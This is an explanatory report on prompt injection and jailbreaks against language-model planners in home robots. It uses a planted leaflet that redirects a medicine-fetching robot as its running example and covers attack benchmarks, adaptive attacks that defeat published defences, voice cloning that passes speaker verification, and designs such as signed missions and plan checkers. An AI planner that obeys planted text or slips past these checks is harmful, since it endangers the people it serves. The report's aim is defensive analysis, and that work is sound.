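The researchers tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model made for robots, with four attacks. Three came from BadRobot. *Conceptual deception* rewords a request so that the harm is harder to recognise, *contextual jailbreak* wraps it in a role-play, and *safety misalignment* exploits planners that refuse in words but still produce the plan. The fourth was RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak from 2024. Of the two defences, Google Prompt is a set of safety instructions, while RoboGuard checks a plan against safety rules and a map of the surroundings. The table gives simple averages over the benchmark's six sets of images:

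| Measure | No defence | Google Prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception succeeds | 75.6% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| RoboPAIR succeeds | 56.7% | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| Contextual jailbreak succeeds | 21.6% | 8.5% | 19.1% |
| Safety misalignment succeeds | 9.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Attacks rejected, all four types | 59.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| Harmless goals accepted | 93.7% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

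About a third of the attacks still worked against each defence. Neither did much to stop conceptual deception, which is the closest of the four to the leaflet because its wording looks innocent. When RoboGuard translated an order into a plan, it sometimes dropped the words that made the order dangerous, such as "boiling" or "violently". The results also varied a lot between sets of images. Google Prompt raised the rejection rate from 81% to 95% on one set of robot scenes but lowered it from 57.5% to 54.5% on driving scenes.

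In Yeke and colleagues' tests, the model accepted more harmless goals with a defence than without one in 11 of 12 comparisons, so their figures hardly show the clear trade-off between security and usefulness that they describe. The exception was Google Prompt on the researchers' own images, where acceptance fell from 93.3% to 90.0%. RoboGuard's perfect score is odd, because a guard that can only veto plans can't make a model accept goals it would otherwise refuse. The gain may come from how the benchmark combines the model's decision with the guard's.

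The benchmark also leaves out most of what makes the leaflet difficult. The attacker gave the order himself, the model received one still image and answered "okay" or "deny", and no robot moved. A cautious defence might be a bigger problem on a real chore, where one mistaken refusal in 16 steps can leave the job unfinished.

Four other models took the test without the attacks or defences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rejected 98.3% of the plainly worded harmful goals and accepted 94.9% of the harmless ones. The Google model rejected 88.4% of the harmful goals and accepted 97.6% of the harmless ones. These figures don't show how well Claude Haiku 4.5 would have handled conceptual deception.

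### How well current models resist by themselves

Models released in 2026 resist injection far better than GPT-4o did, at least as software agents that browse, write code and use other programs. Much of the evidence comes from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests in hijacking AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. Gray Swan then runs attacks from the contests against newer models.

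Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from these collections in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July. OpenAI's are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. Gray Swan also launched its own public tracker in December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the scores. In all three, the attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario:

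| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 27.0% | OpenAI |
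| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open) | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different scores, presumably because the collections of attacks differed, so small gaps between scores from different sources mean little. The gap between Nvidia's open model and the rest is too large to dismiss. A robot maker might well choose an open model to save money or to keep the robot working offline, and the robot would then need much stronger protection around the planner.

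OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the score partly reflects practice against the same attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

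The same tests suggest that source ranking works best against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, which arrive in text such as an email or a web page. In a direct attack, two sources clearly conflict and the model has a rule for settling the conflict. In an indirect attack, the model can't simply disregard the text, because it may contain facts the user wants the model to use.

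The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a much better result for Opus 5 in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. However, a model that failed in 2% of scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 129. None of these tests involved a camera-equipped robot in a home.

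### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Replaying old attacks shows whether a model resists what earlier attackers thought of. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a batch of wordings, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best wordings to write the next batch.

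| Defence against injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or suspicious | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or suspicious | 71% |
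| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

A standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the same scenarios.

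These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, saw the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. Someone writing a malicious leaflet may have neither advantage. The defences also protected older models, so a 95% success rate against spotlighting doesn't mean that a leaflet would hijack Opus 5 as often. Even so, a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will perform against someone who studies it. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

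RoboJailBench may overstate how well its defences work. Its software generates and stores the RoboPAIR prompts in advance, so the attacker apparently had no chance to revise them after seeing how Google Prompt or RoboGuard responded.

In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes the same gap in a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Attacks succeeded 0.00% of the time in a commissioned test, but a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

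Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used two automated tools to attack a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They then retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. When they tried new attacks on 40 tasks that the original model was known to fail, the most effective one hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in thousands of different wordings.

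Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The training did not make the model less useful, since Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before it and 65.0% after. This looks like the most promising kind of screening against planted orders, but, like a monitor of the robot's actions, it probably wouldn't stop a planted order to go to the hall cupboard.

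### When one attempt in a hundred succeeds

Suppose a defence is good enough that only 1% of attempts get through. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%. The attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 attempts. A defence that lets through one attempt in 1,000 would cut the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

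Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 2025 Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. (The last figure matches the 63% above by coincidence.) The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others fail early, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely facing one of the resistant ones.

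The lack of independence can also harm households, because robots that run the same model on nearly the same text will tend to resist the attack or be misled together. If a company prints the same false label on a product that goes to 10,000 homes with the same robot, an attack with a 1% success rate could mislead close to zero robots or close to 10,000, rather than about 100.

An attacker can also test 100 leaflets at home on the same model of robot and post only the one that worked. The manufacturer could have the robot alert its owner after several suspicious messages, which would help against someone who experiments on the man's own robot. It wouldn't help here, because the 99 failures would happen at the attacker's home and the man's robot would receive only one leaflet.

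## Can the robot verify who gave an order and what it permits?

A robot could check where an order came from instead of judging its wording. An attacker can try 100 wordings at home to find one that gets past a filter, but none of them will give him the man's voice or signature. The robot would need to check who spoke, whether anyone altered the message before it reached the planner, and whether the owner permitted this action. If the man reads the leaflet aloud to his daughter over the phone, his words would pass the first two checks because the voice is his and the transcript is accurate. They should fail the third because he hasn't told the robot to go anywhere.

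### Recognising the owner's voice

Speaker verification software turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice rather than the words. The owner records a few samples in advance. When someone gives an order, the software compares the new list *x* with the stored list *y* and accepts the speaker if they are similar enough:

sim(*x*, *y*) ≥ *θ*

The manufacturer chooses the threshold *θ*. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the owner more often. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers and rejects the owner at the same rate.

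On the most widely used test, which uses English speech from media recordings, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report in *ReDimNet2+* an error rate of 0.35% for four-second clips, and 1.99% after they degraded the audio in 26 ways with noise, filters and compression. They warn that a rate below 1% on this test doesn't prove a system will work reliably in real use.

In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) ran 18 public systems on recordings with 11 kinds of difficulty, such as distance, noise and overlapping voices. The best one had an average error rate of 9.96%, although the paper cites a system from the same family with an error rate of 0.14% on the standard test. At 9.96%, a robot would refuse about one in ten of the man's orders and accept about one in ten from a stranger. Borodin and colleagues' system was not among the 18, but the model they started from came second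 with 10.53%.

Household orders are often short, which makes them harder to verify. On one set of recordings, the 18 systems had an average error rate of 31.2% with half a second of speech, about long enough to say "stop", and 4.7% with three seconds. On another set, the averages were 36.1% and 15.6%. When voices overlapped heavily, as they might with a television on, the average was 17.6% on one set and 30.0% on another.

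Children are harder to recognise by their voices than adults. *ChildAugment* (2024) cites studies in which systems trained on adult speech had error rates 40–45% higher on children's speech, so a rate of 10% would become about 14%.

These rates are good enough for convenience features. *Homebot* (2026), a design for a home assistant, uses voice recognition as a lightweight signal of which family member is speaking and applies that person's preferences. A mistake there might start the wrong playlist, but a robot that unlocks doors or handles medicine needs stronger evidence.

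### Cloned and replayed voices

The error rates above are for people speaking in their own voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs. They set their verifier to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, but it accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the recordings made with the three programs.

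The paper's summary describes these as attacks on commercial systems, but the researchers trained the verifier themselves. Its design ranked in the lower half of Shangguan and colleagues' list. The researchers also had 20 minutes of speech from each person. Someone with only a short voicemail from the man might produce a worse clone, though a relative or carer could easily record 20 minutes.

A second program can try to detect synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from the programs it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight other generators. Background noise raised the 0.83% rate to 16.24%, and training with simulated noise lowered that to 2.55%. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined speaker verification with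 clone detection and had an error rate of 2.08% in a 2026 contest. This system also did worse on unfamiliar data.

If a robot used both of Hong and colleagues' programs and their mistakes were independent, roughly one in five of the best clones from an unfamiliar generator would get past both (0.827 × 0.248). At the same setting, the detector would also reject about a quarter of the man's real orders.

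*Liveness detection* checks for signs that a person is physically speaking near the microphone. One method, VoicePop, detects the small bursts of air that people make with consonants such as *p* and *b*, which a loudspeaker reproduces less consistently. In *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) rebuilt VoicePop and measured 69.29% accuracy. About 90% of the recordings they tested were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored higher. The test may have been unfair, because VoicePop's designers meant it to catch replayed recordings rather than synthetic speech. Even so, a robot across the room would probably pick up little of a speaker's breath.

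Smart speakers and robots can also compare the signals from several microphones to detect replayed recordings. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) tested this by recording volunteers' commands and replaying them from exactly where the volunteers had spoken. A detector that had only learned where people usually stand would fail this test.

The planner is poorly suited to any of these checks, even if it processes sound directly. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) found that general audio-language models did little better than guessing when asked to verify a speaker and detect fakes. Special training closed the gap, but a robot maker would have to do that training.

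A perfect voice check would stop spoken commands from the plumber, the television and the cloned voice, including clones delivered by ultrasound or laser, but not the written instructions on the leaflet.

### Signed messages inside the robot

An order passes through several programs between the microphone or camera and the planner. An intruder on the robot's network could change the order or insert a new one. The usual protection is a *digital signature*, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. The receiver can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message.

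The security features of ROS 2 include such signatures, but they are usually off. A set of tools called SROS2 manages these features. *SROS2* (2022) explains that when they are on, programs communicate only with others that have authenticated themselves. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) also describes access control, which limits which approved programs can communicate with each other, and encryption, which stops outsiders from reading or replaying messages.

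A compromised program with valid credentials could still send false scanner readings like those in Dorzhiev's experiment. SROS2 would not have blocked his labels or spoken attacks either, because the robot's own text reader and speech recogniser passed the attacker's words to the planner, and both programs would have signed those words correctly. A signature on the leaflet's sentence would show that it came from the text reader and that nobody altered it on the way, but not who wrote the leaflet.

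Signatures are still useful for tracking where a message came from. In Dorzhiev's robot, the text reader and the speech recogniser published to the same channel, and the planner took its orders from that channel. A manufacturer could give each source its own signed channel, so other software could reliably tell the man's orders from printed text. But the planner then combines everything into one stream, so the robot also needs a check on the planner's output.

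### A signed list of what the robot may do

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes such a check. In its main example, which resembles the leaflet case, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to Station 101, but its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a check for collisions or excessive force would approve it, even though nobody in charge of the robot chose that destination.

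In this design, the planner can only propose actions. Before the robot starts, software turns the owner's request into a structured list of permissions called a *mission*. A language model may help fill in the list, but fixed rules check its format, and the owner must confirm the list before signing it. If the request doesn't clearly identify an object or a place, the software must ask the owner.

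For the pill box, a mission might look like this:

| Part of the mission | What the man signs | What the gate would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | This robot's built-in identity | The same mission on another robot |
| Actions | Drive, pick up, carry, put down | Recording video |
| Object | The pill box, identified by a tag | A similar box |
| Places | Pick up from the kitchen shelf, deliver to the bedside table | Picking up from the hall cupboard |
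| Limits | Normal speed, one box | Driving faster to save time |
| Time | 20:45 to 21:30 | A trip at eleven |
| One-time number | Tonight's trip | A second trip on the same permission |

When the planner proposes an action, another program rewrites it in a standard form with fields for the action, object, places and limits. The authorization gate checks the signature, expiry time, robot identity and one-time number, and then compares the proposal with the mission. It rejects the action if any check fails or a protected field is missing. A separate safety gate judges whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both accept:

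execute = *G*ₐ(*s*, *a*, *t*) ∧ *G*ₛ(*s*, *a*)

Here *G*ₐ is the authorization gate, *G*ₛ is the safety gate, *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and *t* is the time. The symbol ∧ means "and".

If the planner acts on the leaflet, it proposes picking up the pill box from the hall cupboard. The gate rejects the proposal because the signed pickup place is the kitchen shelf, however believable the leaflet is and even if its claim has been in the robot's memory since Monday. A false claim that the man now takes his pills at eleven, which the robot couldn't check by looking, would also fail because the mission expires at 21:30. Comparing proposals with the signed mission would also stop a planner with a backdoor from adding a trip to the knife drawer.

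### Which sources can change the mission

The man may really move his pill box, so there has to be a way to change the mission. AuthGuard-R labels each value with its provenance and has rules for what each source can do. The last column applies the rules to the pill-box house:

| Source | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated owner or operator | Create or change ordinary parts of a mission | The man signs a new pickup place |
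| Authorized supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions | His daughter approves a new medicine |
| Trusted sensors | Update facts such as the robot's position | The robot reports that it is in the kitchen |
| Text from the camera | Describe what is there | The leaflet |
| Speech in the room | Provide untrusted information | The television or a visitor |
| Retrieved documents | Provide information, unless separately authenticated | A fake delivery notice |
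| The planner | Propose actions | A plan to go to the hall cupboard |

The rules apply to each part of the mission separately. Camera input showing that the kitchen door is closed may affect the route, but it can't change where the robot picks up the pill box. The rules treat memory the same way as camera text, so a poisoned entry can influence the planner but can't change the mission.

These rules treat the man's own handwritten note on the fridge as camera text. If he writes that the box is now in the bathroom, the gate will reject the trip there until he signs the change. This makes the robot somewhat less useful, but the gate has no other way to distinguish his note from the leaflet.

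### Replay and the log

Someone might copy a valid mission and send it again later. To prevent this, each mission has a one-time number, and the gate keeps a register of missions that the robot has completed or the owner has cancelled. The register has to survive crashes, because a finished mission could become valid again if the robot restores an old backup after a power cut.

A nightly routine doesn't fit this scheme very well, because the man's permission ends after one trip. He could sign a new mission every evening, but that would take about as much effort as fetching the pills himself. It might be better to sign one mission for 30 numbered trips, each of which the robot can make only once. Chepuri and Srivastava allow for missions with a fixed number of actions, but they didn't test a recurring chore.

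The gate also keeps a log of its decisions, in which each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before:

*Lᵢ* = *H*(*Lᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the record of decision *i*, including the proposed action, time, outcome and evidence, and *H* computes the fingerprint. If someone changes Monday's record, every later fingerprint stops matching. An intruder could still delete or replace the whole log, so the gate regularly signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate service.

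Such a log would show the man's daughter that the planner had proposed the hall cupboard at nine, that the location came from printed text, and that the gate had blocked the proposal. It would help only if she read it, and it couldn't show whether the sensors were right.

### How well the gate worked

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorized actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. They chose unauthorized actions that would pass the safety gate, so that gate alone let all 11 through. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

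They then tested two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received a task along with planted text that appeared to come from a camera, an audio transcript or a printed note. Half the trials used fixed attacks that grew more forceful over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the same model rewrote the attack after each response. The table combines both halves and shows how often the planner proposed what the attacker wanted:

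| What the attacker tried to change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| The goal, such as the destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Who seems to have authorized the change | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The permitted area | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| A limit, such as speed or duration | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The robot's tools, such as turning on a camera | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
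| Total | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

The planners followed the planted change in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more resistant overall, but it usually accepted a different object, which would be a serious weakness in a robot that fetches medicine.

The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. The gate compares a proposed object or place with a list, so it gives the same answer each time it receives the same proposal. The trials covered only six types of change, and neither planner proposed using an extra tool, so the live trials didn't test the gate against extra tools. The model that rewrote the attacks adapted them to the planner's responses, not to the gate. Persuasive wording shouldn't affect the gate, but an attacker could target the software that writes the mission, puts the proposed action into standard form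 or recognises objects.

The gate made one mistake in an early run, when it wrongly allowed the robot to return to its base. The mission should have permitted this only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but it left out that condition. After the researchers added it, the gate rejected the same action. The 109 rejections evidently don't include this case. The mistake shows that the gate can enforce only what the mission contains, and the person who checks the mission at home will usually not be an engineer.

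Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that even an attacker who fully controls the planner can't get an unauthorized action accepted without forging a signature or finding two missions with the same fingerprint. However, the proofs assume that the gate's software is correct, that the action in standard form matches what the robot will physically do, and that the robot's information about its surroundings is right. In the simulator study of misleading stickers, the robot's map recorded the wrong object as the target, so a gate that relied on that map would have approved picking up the wrong object.

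The prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python that process descriptions of actions. The tests involved no robot or simulator, and they included far too few legitimate actions, only seven, to show how often the gate would wrongly reject one. If it wrongly rejected 10% of legitimate actions, and each mistake were independent, it would still have a 48% chance of accepting all seven. At that rate, if one rejection ended a chore, the robot would finish only about 19% of chores with 16 steps.

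The design also needs a planner that writes out its actions. If a vision-language-action model produces no written plan, the gate has no object or destination to compare with the mission.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

AuthGuard-R lets the planner read the leaflet and then checks what the planner proposes. CaMeL, a 2025 design for software agents, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model writes the plan using only the user's request, and a quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but can't use any tools. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every use of a tool.

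The system stores the results of reading untrusted text in *variables*. The plan can pass a variable from one step to the next, but the privileged model never reads its contents.

For the pill-box robot, the plan might be to find out where the box is, go there, pick it up and take it to the bedroom. The leaflet couldn't add a step to this plan, but it could put "hall cupboard" in the envelope for the location, so separation alone would not stop the attack. The robot would also need a rule that the location must come from a trusted source, which is much the same as AuthGuard-R's signed pickup place.

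This kind of design also makes some ordinary requests harder to carry out. If the man asks the robot to read a recipe and get out the ingredients, the plan depends on what the recipe says. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a CaMeL plan can't depend on such text. A similar system called FIDES lets the planner read the recipe but treats everything the planner produces afterwards as untrusted, which limits what the agent can do.

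Estimates differ on how much designs like CaMeL reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to other systems', whereas Kolluri and colleagues say that agents built this way complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it gives the protected agent no human help but in effect assumes that someone approves everything the unprotected agent does.

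*SPA* (2026), which also makes the plan first, shows that blocking the last few attacks can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Without a check on where data came from, four attacks succeeded (about 0.4%). With the check, none succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The check mostly stopped tasks because they used untrusted data in a more trusted tool.

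A home robot could lose more of its usefulness, because almost everything it does depends on what its camera picks up. If the software treated all camera data as untrusted, the robot couldn't even reach for the pill box without breaking the rule. AuthGuard-R's distinction between printed words and trusted sensor readings seems more practical, but the manufacturer then has to make sure the software that recognises objects and positions can be trusted.

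### What a home adds

A signed mission protects best when the chore is specific and always the same, as with the pill box. A hospital's scheduling system can specify a package, a destination and a deadline, but a request at home may be as vague as "tidy up a bit". A mission for that request has to let the robot move many different objects around several rooms and throw some away. If a planted note says that the letters on the table are rubbish, the gate might approve putting them in the bin, because throwing away paper is part of tidying.

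If the robot makes people name every item they want tidied, they will soon stop using it. The household could instead sign a broad permission for tidying that excludes a few things, such as medicine, documents and anything in the study. An attacker could still cause some trouble, but he couldn't use that permission to reach the things that matter most.

A home robot may also get orders from several people. Guests may want a glass of water, children may want their toys, and a carer may need to change the pill routine for a week. Some parts of AuthGuard-R would help with this, including permissions that expire and a rule that riskier actions need more than one approval. It also allows a small set of emergency actions to be approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe position. A household could let anyone stop the robot, let guests request harmless errands, and require both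 the man and his daughter to approve a change of medicine.

Somebody has to keep these permissions up to date, though. If the family forgets to remove a former carer, her signature will still be valid. A current carer who means harm can sign a harmful mission, and the robot will carry it out if the safety gate accepts it.

The signature proves only that someone used the right key, not who used it. If the key is on the man's phone, anyone who can unlock the phone can sign. If a spoken "yes" is enough to sign a mission, a voice clone good enough to pass the voice check could approve the trip to the hall cupboard. A button on the robot or a code on the phone would be safer, but less convenient for someone who bought a robot because he has trouble getting about.

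### Confirmations that people approve by habit

When the gate rejects something, the robot can ask the owner whether to allow it. However, people who get many of these questions start approving them by habit, as Anthropic's coding testers did. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen with household robots.

Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. If an email lists ten jobs, an ordinary agent might ask ten times, but theirs can ask the user once to endorse the whole email and then do all ten. In their tests, the agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. However, they counted the questions the agent would ask and assumed that people would approve the actions, so the tests don't show whether people would catch an attack.

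Mistakenly endorsing a source can also do more harm than mistakenly approving one action. If the man approves a trip to the hall cupboard, he permits only that trip, but if he endorses the leaflet, the robot will trust everything in it. A household robot would probably do better to ask about the specific change and name its source. For example, it could tell him that a printed leaflet lists the hall cupboard as the new place for his pills, and ask if he moved them. He can answer from memory, without knowing anything about prompt injection.

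If the robot stopped to ask the man every time the gate rejected a proposal, an attacker could delay the pills with any leaflet that misled the planner. Instead, the robot could first look on the kitchen shelf, the pickup place in the mission he signed, and ask him only if the box isn't there. Chepuri and Srivastava leave open how the planner should recover from a rejection, and their proofs don't cover attacks that only stop the robot from working.

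## Can harmful actions be stopped and a planted instruction removed?

A signed mission blocks the trip to the hall cupboard, but it doesn't check whether an action is dangerous, and the leaflet's claim stays in the robot's memory. The planner could propose the same trip every night until someone finds the claim and deletes it.

### Turning safety rules into a check on the plan

Software can't directly enforce a rule as vague as "don't harm people". Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how RoboGuard turns such rules into exact constraints for the place the robot is in:

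1. The manufacturer gives RoboGuard some general rules and a list of the robot's functions. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to hurt anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its software builds a map of places, objects and the routes between them.
3. A language model separate from the planner works through the rules one by one and decides what each means for the current map. It never receives the user's orders, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it.
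4. This model writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually happen. RoboGuard then joins them: φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.
5. Conventional software runs the planned actions through the constraints in order. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out.

Suppose the map shows broken glass in the hall. The rule about hazardous areas could become □¬goto(hall), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". This would block the trip to the hall cupboard only until someone swept up the glass.

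Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the original plan as far as safety allows, but the published algorithm either passes the whole plan or replaces it with the safety constraints alone. They prove that the result satisfies the constraints whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover a constraint that the language model failed to write.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner and seven harmful goals, such as blocking an emergency exit or running into a person. They worded each goal ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack:

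| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful order stated plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Order inside a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, revised against the protected robot | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map and the constraints | Not applicable | 5.2% |

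The protected robot still completed every safe task. In tests with 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. According to the paper's conclusion, RoboGuard keeps unsafe behaviour under 3% even against attackers, but the rate in the last row of the table is higher.

Most of the protection depends on the language model reasoning step by step. In the simulated office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. Some cases required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

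The attackers in these tests changed the robot's orders. Other attackers might use a sticker or a leaflet to change the robot's map instead, and Ravichandran and colleagues concede that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail.

### RoboGuard in other researchers' tests

RoboGuard did much worse in a later test, as it had in RoboJailBench. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) found that it authorized 39% of unsafe commands and only 74.7% of safe ones. In 30 simulated scenes where every command was hazardous, it authorized 28.

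The most likely explanation is that three general rules covered the seven goals in the original study well but not the wider range of household hazards in the later one. Obi and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system, SafeGate, on commands they had assembled themselves.

SafeGate first uses a language model to check the command, the surroundings and the robot's information about the person for four kinds of hazard: physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities and dangerous consequences. If someone asks the robot to take hot coffee to their daughter, the model should flag that her age is unknown. SafeGate then matches the hazards to human-written templates and uses fixed rules to authorize the command, reject it or ask for more information.

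Authorized commands come with a contract that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and during the task.

SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. This doesn't rule out a small failure rate, because a system that authorized 3% of unsafe commands would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 100. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous scenes, but a robot that refused everything would get the same result, so this test alone doesn't show that SafeGate can distinguish hazardous scenes from safe ones.

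The benchmark's ambiguous commands are more relevant to a household. The right response is to ask a question, but SafeGate did so for only 28.3% of them. GPT-4o with a simple safety prompt asked about 91.3%, although it also put off nearly half of the safe commands. The man's request for his pill box is ambiguous because it doesn't say where the box is, so a robot might act on a guess or on the text of a leaflet.

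None of the commands came from planted text, and the report of the real-robot tests gives no success rates.

### Judging a plan one step at a time

A plan can be harmful even if every action in it looks harmless. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated chores in between.

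PROTEA first reduces the description of the home to the objects that the plan involves. A language model then judges whether each action is safe, using a record of the earlier actions and the current state of those objects. If it finds the action safe, a second call to a language model updates that state. A chore with 16 steps would therefore need up to 32 extra calls.

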